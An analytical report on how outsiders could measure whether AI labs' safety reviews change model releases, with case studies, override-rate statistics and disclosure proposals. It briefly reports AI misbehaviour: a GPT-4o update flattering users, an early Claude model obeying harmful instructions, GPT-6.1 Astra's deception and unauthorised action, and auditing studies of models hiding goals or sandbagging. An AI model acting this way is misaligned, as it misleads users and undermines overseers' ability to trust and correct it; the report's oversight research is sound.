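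Apollo advised against deploying an early version of the model, but Anthropic released a later one, a difference that a simple table of recommendations and deployments would miss. Anthropic wrote that it had largely fixed the underlying problem, which it linked to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. It is unclear whether Anthropic followed or rejected the advice, since the published advice does not include a verdict from Apollo on the final model.

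Apollo's influence is equally uncertain. Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour in early versions, and the company would have kept training the model anyway. Apollo may have led staff to treat the problem as more urgent, but they might have fixed it on the same schedule without outside advice.

### Two launches of GPT-4o

The clearest case of a review failing to stop a launch is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model too flattering and agreeable, even towards users who expressed dangerous ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

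In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI described its decision to launch the update in more detail than it usually gives. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had produced good results, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

The testers apparently did not formally recommend against the launch, so "override" may be too strong a word. But there is little doubt that they raised concerns beforehand and that OpenAI launched the update anyway. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent an account that made its own judgment look poor, though it might never have published that account if the update had not already failed in public.

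The failure may have given later reviews more influence. In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when its usual measurements looked good. Nearly 17 months later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception. No public evidence links the two decisions, but someone who tracked only GPT-6.1 Astra would miss the possibility that an earlier mistake led to the rule behind its cancellation.

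The original GPT-4o launch in May 2024 is a weaker case. In July, The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that employees had received invitations to a launch party before the company knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

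If the report is right, OpenAI fitted its safety review to the launch date rather than letting the review influence the date. That would not mean executives overrode a warning, because no one has shown that the testers reached an unfavourable verdict. A week of tests could also have been enough if the model was not much more dangerous than the one before it. The case is now mainly of historical interest, since it came only five months after OpenAI adopted the first version of its framework.

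### The cases compared

The table below rates the evidence for the route in the first column, not how important the change was. The evidence is strong if an outsider documented the events or the company admitted something embarrassing. It is moderate if the company's account fits public dates or a decision that disadvantaged the company, and weak if an ordinary alternative explanation fits the events about as well.

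| Route | Case | What happened | Main alternative explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, or possibly a delay | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI withheld the model after tests of deception and unauthorised action | Public pressure to slow down | Moderate |
| Delay | GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI postponed parts of development and release by several weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Moderate |
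| Change in terms | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI limited cybersecurity use and added monitoring | Similar limits already applied to the previous model | Moderate |
| Change in terms | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI strengthened one layer of biological safeguards | The early version was unfinished | Strong |
| Change in terms | Dots, September 2026 | OpenAI changed when the agents must ask for confirmation | Routine correction of faults | Moderate |
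| Change in terms | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic offered the model only through partners | Running costs or sales strategy | Weak |
| Change in the model | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic released a later version than the one Apollo advised against | Anthropic had found the problem itself | Weak |
| Anticipation | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Reviewers approved models with existing safeguards | The review had no effect | Weak |
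| No effect on the launch | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI launched despite testers' doubts, then withdrew the update | Testers had not formally objected | Strong |
| No effect on the launch | GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI reportedly compressed its tests to meet a launch date | The tests were short but adequate | Weak |

The best-documented effect of a safety review is also one of the smallest, because SecureBio could test the same safeguard before and after a change. No outsider could compare OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra before and after the safety tests.

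All the cases in the table come from OpenAI and Anthropic. There appears to be no equally well-sourced account of a safety review changing, or failing to change, a particular release at Google, Meta or xAI. Reviews at those companies could be less influential, or the companies could disclose less about them. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ too much in what they publish for a fair comparison, and OpenAI has more cases partly because it had many releases in the autumn of 2026.

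Outsiders are more likely to hear about some kinds of decisions than others, so these cases are not a representative sample. Stopping a release for safety reasons makes a company look responsible, which gives it a reason to publicise the decision. OpenAI's head of safety systems, for example, gave an interview about GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies have less reason to reveal that executives rejected a warning, and outsiders usually learn of it from a leak or after a visible failure, as with GPT-4o. When reviewers approve a model without asking for anything, journalists have little to report. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published safety reports on six launches or updates, but only its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra prompted headlines about a safety decision.

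A hypothetical lab that makes 50 release decisions shows how misleading such a record can be:

| What the review did | Decisions made | Decisions the public hears about |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the release | 2 | 2 |
| Delayed or changed it | 5 | 4 |
| Objected, but leaders went ahead | 3 | 1 |
| Changed nothing and raised no objection | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 9 |

The review changed seven of the 50 decisions (14 per cent), but six of the nine that became public (67 per cent). The public cases also make the leaders look more willing to accept objections than they were. The leaders rejected three of the reviewers' ten objections, but only one of the seven that became public. Collecting more news stories would not correct these errors, because nobody reports most of the missing decisions.

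## Measures outsiders could compute, and how many decisions they need

News reports leave out most release decisions, so outsiders need a complete list from the lab to calculate a reliable rate. The list would have to include the reviewers' recommendation and the leaders' response for each model. Regulators may already hold some of this information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to European rules that require companies to explain in their model reports why they decided to deploy.

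With a complete list, an outsider could sort the reviewed models into four groups and count each one:

| | Leaders released the model as proposed | Leaders changed, delayed or withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommended release | a | b |
| Reviewers objected | c | d |

An objection here means any recommendation against releasing the model as proposed, including a request for stronger safeguards. A narrower definition would not work for OpenAI, because its Safety Advisory Group cannot recommend refusing a release outright.

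### Overrides of negative recommendations

The override rate for objections is c ÷ (c + d). If it is high, leaders usually release models over their reviewers' objections, so the recommendations can have little influence. If it is low, leaders usually hold back the models reviewers object to, though they might have done so anyway. The rate will also be low if reviewers object only when they expect leaders to agree.

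This rate ignores approvals, which are most of the record, because a launch after an approval is very weak evidence that leaders follow their reviewers. A company that ignored its reviewers would also launch most of its models. Suppose that deferential leaders follow 95 per cent of their reviewers' recommendations, and that indifferent leaders release 90 per cent of models as proposed whatever the reviewers think. After an approval, a launch is only 1.06 times as likely under deferential leaders as under indifferent ones (0.95 ÷ 0.90). After an objection, deferential leaders are 9.5 times as likely to hold the model back (0.95 ÷ 0.10). The ratios from independent cases multiply, so about 42 approved launches would provide as much evidence as one heeded objection.

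A lab may have very few objections to count. If leaders override each objection with probability p, they will heed n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest override rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a lab's reviewers objected three times and its leaders heeded every objection, the upper bound on the override rate is 63 per cent, so leaders who override most objections could produce that record by luck. With 20 objections, all heeded, the bound falls to 14 per cent. The formula assumes that leaders are equally likely to override every objection and decide each case independently, which makes a lab that has faced only mild objections look better than it should.

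The FDA's larger record gives a more precise estimate. Daval and colleagues counted 66 votes against new drugs, and the agency had overridden 8 of them one year after the vote, or 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 22 per cent. Counting later approvals raises the rate to 33 per cent, with an interval of 23 to 46 per cent. An outsider studying a lab should therefore choose the follow-up window before counting. Otherwise, a model that leaders withhold in March and release unchanged in May could count as either a heeded objection or an override.

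### How long it would take to collect enough objections

Leading labs release roughly one model a month. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record 11 Claude model launches between 5 February and 7 October 2026. The restricted launch of Mythos Preview in April and another launch in November bring the total to 13. For OpenAI, *OpenAI API models*, a page on the product-lifespan tracker endoflife.date, lists 16 dates between December 2025 and November 2026 on which new text models became available to software developers. Those launches cover only eight version numbers, from 5.2 to 6.2, so counting each version number as one major release would halve the total.

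Nobody outside the labs knows how often their reviewers object. FDA committees voted against 30 per cent of new drugs, but the FDA tends to send them its harder cases. A lab's reviewers see routine models too, which should make objections rarer, although a request for one extra safeguard also counts as an objection here. The table shows the waiting times at 12 releases a year if reviewers object to 30 per cent or 10 per cent of them:

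| Objections, all heeded | Upper bound on the override rate | One lab, 30% objections | One lab, 10% objections | Five labs pooled, 30% | Five labs pooled, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 0.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 20 | 14% | 5.6 years | 17 years | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 29 | 10% | 8.1 years | 24 years | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 59 | 5% | 16 years | 49 years | 3.3 years | 9.8 years |

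Collecting enough decisions from one lab would take so long that its reviewers, leaders and rules would all change before the numbers became useful. OpenAI reorganised its risk assessment work in the summer of 2026, and Constantin, citing Business Insider, reported in August that twelve executives had already left the company that year. An override rate averaged over six years would combine the decisions of several different groups of people.

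Pooling decisions from five labs makes it possible to collect enough data in a reasonable time, but it hides differences between the labs. If three labs have ten objections each and three overrides in total, the pooled override rate is 10 per cent, even if all three overrides happened at the same lab. Comparing labs reliably takes far more data. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between a lab that overrides 10 per cent of objections and one that overrides 30 per cent, a researcher would need about 62 objections from each. If each lab made 12 releases a year and 30 per cent of them drew an objection, collecting that many would take about 17 years.

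A single override is easier to interpret than a series of objections that leaders heeded. It proves that they are willing to release a model against advice, and the reasons they gave at the time may indicate when they would do it again.

### Kappa and the modification rate

Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, uses all four groups:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) ÷ [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

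A high kappa means leaders release the models that reviewers approve and hold back the ones that reviewers object to. A kappa near zero means the recommendation does not help predict the decision. Computing kappa requires the same data as the override rate, plus the approvals.

Kappa is extremely unstable with numbers like a lab's. Suppose reviewers approve 11 models, which the leaders release, and object to one. If the leaders hold that one back, kappa is 1. If they release it, kappa is 0, even though they agreed with their reviewers on 11 of the 12 models. If the reviewers never object and the leaders release everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa also treats shelving an approved model for commercial reasons as a disagreement just as serious as releasing a model despite a warning.

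The modification rate is the share of reviewed models that the lab changed because of the review before approving them. Computing it requires two dated versions of each launch plan, one from before the review and one as approved, and a record of who asked for each change. A high rate could mean that reviewers are demanding, that developers submit careless drafts, or that the lab counts trivial edits. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because developers may have learned what the reviewers will require.

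*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Each fix would add one to m, but calculating a rate also requires counting the models on which the testers found nothing to fix.

It is harder to tell whether a safety review caused a change when the lab makes the change itself. The monitoring that OpenAI added to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra resembles a system it already ran internally, so engineers may have planned to extend it before any reviewer asked. An outsider could count only changes that were missing from the earlier plan and that reviewers requested in writing. This rule would exclude changes requested only in conversation, but it would stop a lab from taking credit for changes it had already scheduled.

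### Days of delay

To estimate how long a review delayed a launch, an outsider needs a forecast of the launch date from before the review. Launches also slip for ordinary reasons, so the calculation subtracts the usual slip:

delay attributed to the review = (actual date − forecast date) − average slip of launches with no objection

A large positive figure suggests that the objection caused a delay the lab would have preferred to avoid. A figure near zero suggests that leaders fitted the review into the existing schedule, or that the schedule already allowed for it.

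Outsiders can partly measure how long reviews delay launches without a lab's help, by asking forecasters to predict launch dates. The forecasters should predict when the model will launch if reviewers raise no objection, because otherwise they may allow for a difficult review and make the measured delay too small. A cooperating lab could give its own planned date to a third party before the review began, but it could defeat the test by adding a month to every planned date.

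Even the launch date can be unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and general access followed on 9 July. Any estimate of delay changes by 13 days depending on which date is used.

The reason for a delay can be harder to establish than its length. Anthropic waited 63 days after the restricted launch of Mythos Preview before it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". This suggests that safety work accounted for some of the 63 days. But Anthropic might have needed part of that time anyway to finish the new model, and Penn was explaining a decision that made the company look careful.

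Three days after that launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. It began restoring access on 1 July, as the American government lifted export controls on Claude models, according to *U.S. lifts export controls on Claude models*. Counting the 19-day suspension as a result of Anthropic's own safety review would probably attribute a government's decision to the company.

Ordinary variation in launch dates also makes small effects hard to detect. If launch dates typically miss the forecast by about 20 days in either direction, a researcher would need more than 30 launches with objections and as many without to have a good chance of detecting a two-week delay.

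### The share of releases that get a full review

This measure is the share of all releases that were fully reviewed. When the share is low, the other measures describe only part of what the lab does, and perhaps the easier part.

The calculation requires a definition of a full review, which public documents do not provide. For instance, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has listed eight recent safety documents: four complete cards and four addenda or updates. One of the addenda was for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A short addendum may follow a thorough review, so counting documents by title would give only a rough estimate.

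In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based its risk assessment partly on an earlier one for Fable 5, because Opus 5 was not more capable overall. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier either, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic still tested it in several areas and judged its alignment risk very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A rule that exempted every model behind the frontier would have missed that increase.

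A workable definition of a full review might require new tests in each area of risk, a separate assessment of safeguards and a written recommendation. Outsiders should also report which models lacked a full review. Two labs that each skip the review for one release in ten have the same share of fully reviewed models, even if one skipped a minor update and the other skipped its most powerful model.

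### Twelve planned releases at an invented lab

The lab in this example plans 12 releases in a year. The last column shows what would have happened without the review, which an outsider could not see.

| Plan | Review | Recommendation | Leaders' decision | Days late | Without the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Release | Released | 4 | Same |
| 2 | Full | Release, after engineers fix a fault the reviewers found | Released with the fix | 12 | Released without the fix, 4 days late |
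| 3 | Full | Release, with a limit on use | Released with the limit | 6 | Same, because lawyers had already asked for the limit |
| 4 | Full | Release | Released | 0 | Same |
| 5 | Full | Release | Released | 5 | Same |
| 6 | Full | Release | Shelved as too costly | – | Same |
| 7 | Full | Object until the lab adds a filter | Released with the filter | 26 | Released without the filter, 14 days late for lack of chips |
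| 8 | Full | Object | Shelved | – | Same, because the model performed badly |
| 9 | Full | Object | Released as proposed | 3 | Same |
| 10 | Brief check | None | Released | 3 | Same |
| 11 | Brief check | None | Released | 6 | Same |
| 12 | Brief check | None | Released | 4 | Same |

The review changed two of the 12 outcomes, plans 2 and 7, so its influence is 17 per cent. An outsider with the other columns would reach several different conclusions:

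| Measure | Calculation | Result | Result if plan 9 gets only a brief check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate for objections | 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| Kappa | a = 5, b = 1, c = 1, d = 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Modification rate | Plans 2, 3 and 7, out of 9 | 33% | 38% |
| Delay per objection | 14.5 days − 5 days | 9.5 days | 21 days |
| Share fully reviewed | 9 of 12 | 75% | 67% |
| Influence, which outsiders cannot see | Plans 2 and 7, out of 12 | 17% | 17% |

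The leaders heeded two of the three objections, but only one of the objections changed what they did, because they would have shelved plan 8 anyway. The override rate has a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 79 per cent, so it is almost no evidence of how these leaders treat objections in general. The modification rate is too high because the lab logged the lawyers' limit on plan 3 as coming from the reviewers.

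Kappa depends on how plan 7 is classified. The reviewers objected to the original proposal and the leaders changed it, so the case counts as agreement in the table. An outsider who recorded only whether each model was released would count it as disagreement, and kappa would fall from 0.50 to 0.18.

The delay formula overcounts some delays and undercounts others. It attributes 21 days of plan 7's slip to the review, but the review caused only 12 of them and a chip shortage caused the rest. It counts none of the eight days that the reviewers added to plan 2, because they had recommended release by the end. It also leaves out the shelved models, because they have no launch date.

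The last column of results shows how easily the lab could improve its record. If it classed plan 9 as a minor update, its reviewers would never make the objection that its leaders overrode. The lab would still release the same model in the same form, and the review's influence would not change. Yet the override rate would fall to zero, and kappa, the modification rate and the delay per objection would all rise. Only the share of releases fully reviewed would get worse, so outsiders should never accept the other measures without it.

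### Comparing models on either side of a threshold

The measures described so far cannot separate a review's effect from the effect of the facts it uncovered. Researchers can separate the two if similar models are treated differently for a reason that has little to do with how dangerous they are. A capability threshold could provide such a reason. For example, a lab might require extra safeguards for models that score 50 or higher on a test. Models that score 49 and 51 should be about equally dangerous, so any large difference in their safeguards or launch delays probably comes from the rule.

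The outcome to compare is usually the terms of release. A model can cross a threshold and still be released with restrictions, as GPT-6 Astra was, so a study that recorded only whether it was released would show no effect from the review.

Outsiders could use this design without a lab's cooperation if labs published exact thresholds and scores, but labs seldom do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies and gave each less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. The companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

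As a precaution, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, so models on both sides of the threshold may get the same treatment.

A lab could also stop training just short of a threshold, or choose the test that gives the lower score. Researchers would then find an unusual number of models just below the threshold and few just above it. That would ruin the comparison, but it would be evidence that labs anticipate the threshold, because developers have no reason to avoid one that has no consequences for them. The main obstacle is that each lab releases only about 12 models a year, so few will ever fall close to the same threshold.

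### Testing for pressure from rivals

If leaders take safety objections seriously only when doing so requires little sacrifice, they should override a larger share of them just after a competitor launches a model. A researcher could compare the override rate for objections made within two weeks of a rival's launch with the rate at other times. Rival launch dates are public, but the lab would have to provide the dates of the objections and the leaders' responses.

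Labs now launch models so often that the comparison is difficult. If two rivals each released 12 models a year at random times, about 60 per cent of days would fall within two weeks after a launch. The results would also depend on what counts as a launch. Of the 11 Claude launches in Anthropic's notes, three came within two weeks after OpenAI made a new text model available to developers. Two more, on 5 February and 22 September 2026, came on the same day as an OpenAI launch. Claude Sonnet 5 came four days after the GPT-5.6 preview but before its general release. The number of Claude launches under recent pressure from OpenAI could therefore be three, five or six.

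Leaders may also anticipate a rival's launch, in which case they would be under as much pressure in the weeks before it as in the weeks after. The new model can change the reviewers' advice too. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so a reviewer who follows such a policy may withdraw an objection once a rival has released something similar. The override rate would then stay flat even though competition had weakened the review. Researchers should compare how often reviewers object in the two periods, as well as how often leaders override them. Detecting a rise in overrides from 10 to 30 per cent would again take about 62 objections in each period.

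### A blind second panel

A lab could give the same file to a second panel that does not know the first panel's recommendation, the planned launch date or what the leaders want. This would require the lab's full cooperation because the file would contain confidential test results.

In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran a similar experiment on its own reviewers by sending a random 10 per cent of submitted papers to two separate committees without telling either. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported that the committees disagreed about accepting 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.34, half the kappa for the FDA and its advisers.

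The committees agreed even less about ethical concerns, which are closer to a safety reviewer's work. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. A lab's reviewers might be more consistent, because a conference can accept only a limited share of papers and so has many borderline cases. Still, outsiders should know how often two panels disagree before treating a disagreement between reviewers and leaders as meaningful.

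A second panel can also show whether a lab's own reviewers are holding back. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model too early to meet a deadline. If outsiders objected to six of 20 models and the internal team to only one, that pressure would be a plausible explanation, but the internal team might instead have known about safeguards that the file didn't mention.

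To measure influence directly, the lab could toss a coin to decide which panel's report its leaders see first. When the panels disagreed, chance would determine whether the leaders first saw an approval or an objection. They would record a provisional decision, then read the other report before making the final one, so that no warning about a dangerous model was hidden from them. Suppose the panels disagreed about 20 models, and the leaders provisionally held back eight of the ten for which they first saw the objection and two of the ten for which they first saw the approval. Seeing the objection first, rather than the approval, would have raised the chance of holding a model back by 60 percentage points, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by luck (p = 0.02).

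At the NeurIPS rate of disagreement, a lab with 12 releases a year would have about three usable cases in that time and would need about seven years to collect 20. Five labs together could collect them in about 18 months. The experiment would fail if the leaders learned both verdicts in advance, or if they made the provisional decision carelessly because they knew it was not final. It would also fail if the staff who wrote the file left out the evidence that mattered, since both panels would then miss the same problem.

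### A file with a planted flaw

An auditor can test whether reviewers notice a serious problem by showing them one. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office did this in 2008 and 2009 to three ethics boards that approve medical experiments on people. The investigators invented a company, a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence and a surgical device of a type that the FDA considers a significant risk, and sent the boards the study plan.

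One board judged the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously. It accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, though it could have checked this in a public database. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one of them called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the researcher's fake credentials. The test proved that a dangerous study could get through, but three boards are too few to show how often that would happen, and the investigators had chosen boards with light paperwork requirements.

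Larger tests can measure how much reviewers miss. Researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter found one or none.

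Researchers have tried something similar with AI models. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which they trained a model to chase high scores in unintended ways and to conceal that goal. Three of four teams that had not been told about the goal found it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a test with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed. The researchers could not estimate a detection rate because they had only one team of investigators, who could not repeat the test once they knew the answers.

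A lab's reviewers would be harder to deceive than an ethics board, because they know their company's models and can ask the engineers about a strange result. The auditor would need a few insiders to alter a real file or train a hidden fault into a real model. The test would fail if the plan leaked or the fault was obvious. Reviewers who expected a planted fault might also examine every file more carefully, which would improve the reviews but make the results a poor guide to how the lab had worked before.

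Catching the planted flaw would show only that the reviewers were competent. To learn whether their objection changed the decision, the auditor would also have to keep the leaders unaware of the test and see whether they tried to launch anyway. Someone above the leaders who knew about the planted flaw, such as a board member, would need the power to stop the release.

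## What labs would have to disclose, and how disclosures could be checked or gamed

A lab could make most of these measures possible by publishing about one page for each planned release. The page would mostly contain dates, version names and short statements of what people recommended and decided. It would not need to include test results, training methods or details of safeguards, which labs often have good reasons to keep secret.

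### The smallest useful record

The table lists seven items and compares them with what the three labs publish now.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version reviewed | Partly: some cards describe earlier versions | Partly: some cards describe earlier versions | Partly: the model card names the released model |
| Planned release date and terms, fixed before the review | No | No | No |
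| Recommendation and its date | Sometimes the gist, without a date | No separate recommendation exists | No |
| Number of reviewers who dissented | No | No | No |
| Conditions the reviewers set | Lists safeguards, but not who asked for them | Lists safeguards, but not who asked for them | Lists safeguards, but not who asked for them |
| Final decision and its date | Launch date only | Launch date only | Launch date only |
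| Reasons for any override | Reasons for release, but no statement that it was an override | Reasons why benefits justify the risk | No |

The planned release date and terms matter most because they are the closest evidence outsiders could get of what leaders would have decided without the review. With the other items, they would let outsiders calculate the override rate, kappa, the modification rate and the days of delay.

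The lab should also number its planned releases in order and keep a page for each, including abandoned models and updates that got only a brief check. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether pages were missing.

Anthropic already promises something similar for models that only its staff use. Under its current policy, if it starts using a significantly riskier model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Publishing the same account of every public launch would supply much of the missing record.

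### What the FDA makes public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory committees to meet in public, with exceptions for things like trade secrets. The FDA posts transcripts that show how each named member voted. It also sets a target date for deciding each application, and companies usually announce that date, so outsiders can see when a decision is late. For a drug that goes to a committee and wins approval, the public has almost everything in the table.

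The weakest item is the reason for an override. The FDA does not have to publish a direct reply to its advisers, and a reader who wants one must search the review files. At the FDA's June 2024 public meeting on its use of advisory committees, some speakers asked the agency to explain decisions that differ from the committees' advice.

The FDA long kept its rejection letters confidential unless it later approved the product. In July 2025 it put more than 200 of them in one public database, all for products it had since approved. That September it released 89 more, for products it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them.

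Companies' own announcements had been a poor substitute for the FDA's rejection letters. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases matched only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14 per cent, and for 11 letters the company issued no press release. What the public knows about OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra also comes from the company's own summary.

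### Legal duties in late 2026

No law in California, New York or the European Union clearly requires a lab to disclose what its safety reviewers recommended.

| Law | Status | Who receives the information | Does it cover the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
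| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2027 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to meet AI Act duties that began in August 2025 | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Partly |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The framework must describe how the company considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company can comply by describing the procedure once, without disclosing its outcome for any particular model.

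SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab that chose to publish its reviewers' recommendations could face legal consequences for lying about them. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of the company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. New York amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to SB 53, but gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

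The EU Code comes closest to covering the recommendation. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators' input informed the decision. The company could probably satisfy this by listing the steps it took, without adding that its own reviewers had objected. The Commission could ask about such objections, since under the AI Act's timetable it gained the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026. The public would see only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

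Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law go further and require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. That would give the public a second opinion on the risks, but it wouldn't reveal whether executives had followed the lab's own risk assessment.

### Why the labs' policies don't fill the gap

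If a lab's policy were precise enough, outsiders could work out from published test results what the reviewers must have recommended. Stelling and colleagues' study of 12 companies' frameworks suggests this is rarely possible.

The researchers scored each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the supporting passage and their reasoning.

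The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. The median score on governance was 20 per cent, although a company that copied the best practice of its peers would have scored 75 per cent.

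These scores rate companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a badly written policy can score lower than a reckless company with a well-written one. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks. But the finding about prediction does not depend on the exact scores. When a policy allows several decisions, only a record of the reviewers' recommendation can show which one they wanted.

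### Outside reviewers and evaluators inside labs

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its risk assessments. Its policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

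In a full review, the external reviewers receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board getting it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, say where they disagree and judge whether the redactions are fair. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then, so the reviewers can influence only later decisions.

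Anthropic has also commissioned lighter reviews from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions before publication.

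METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later.

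The review also showed outsiders how the public report differed from the private one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called exceeding two plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was not false, but it left out most of the doubt. A published summary of a safety recommendation could easily do the same.

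On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced closer access for independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team now has access like an employee's, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

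Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, reveal that there were redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. That would be a weak reason to hide a safety recommendation, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from knowing that three reviewers opposed its release.

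Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require such access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in labs, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

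Critics had already attacked Amodei for trusting the industry too much in his first essay on the subject, published in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether companies should police themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

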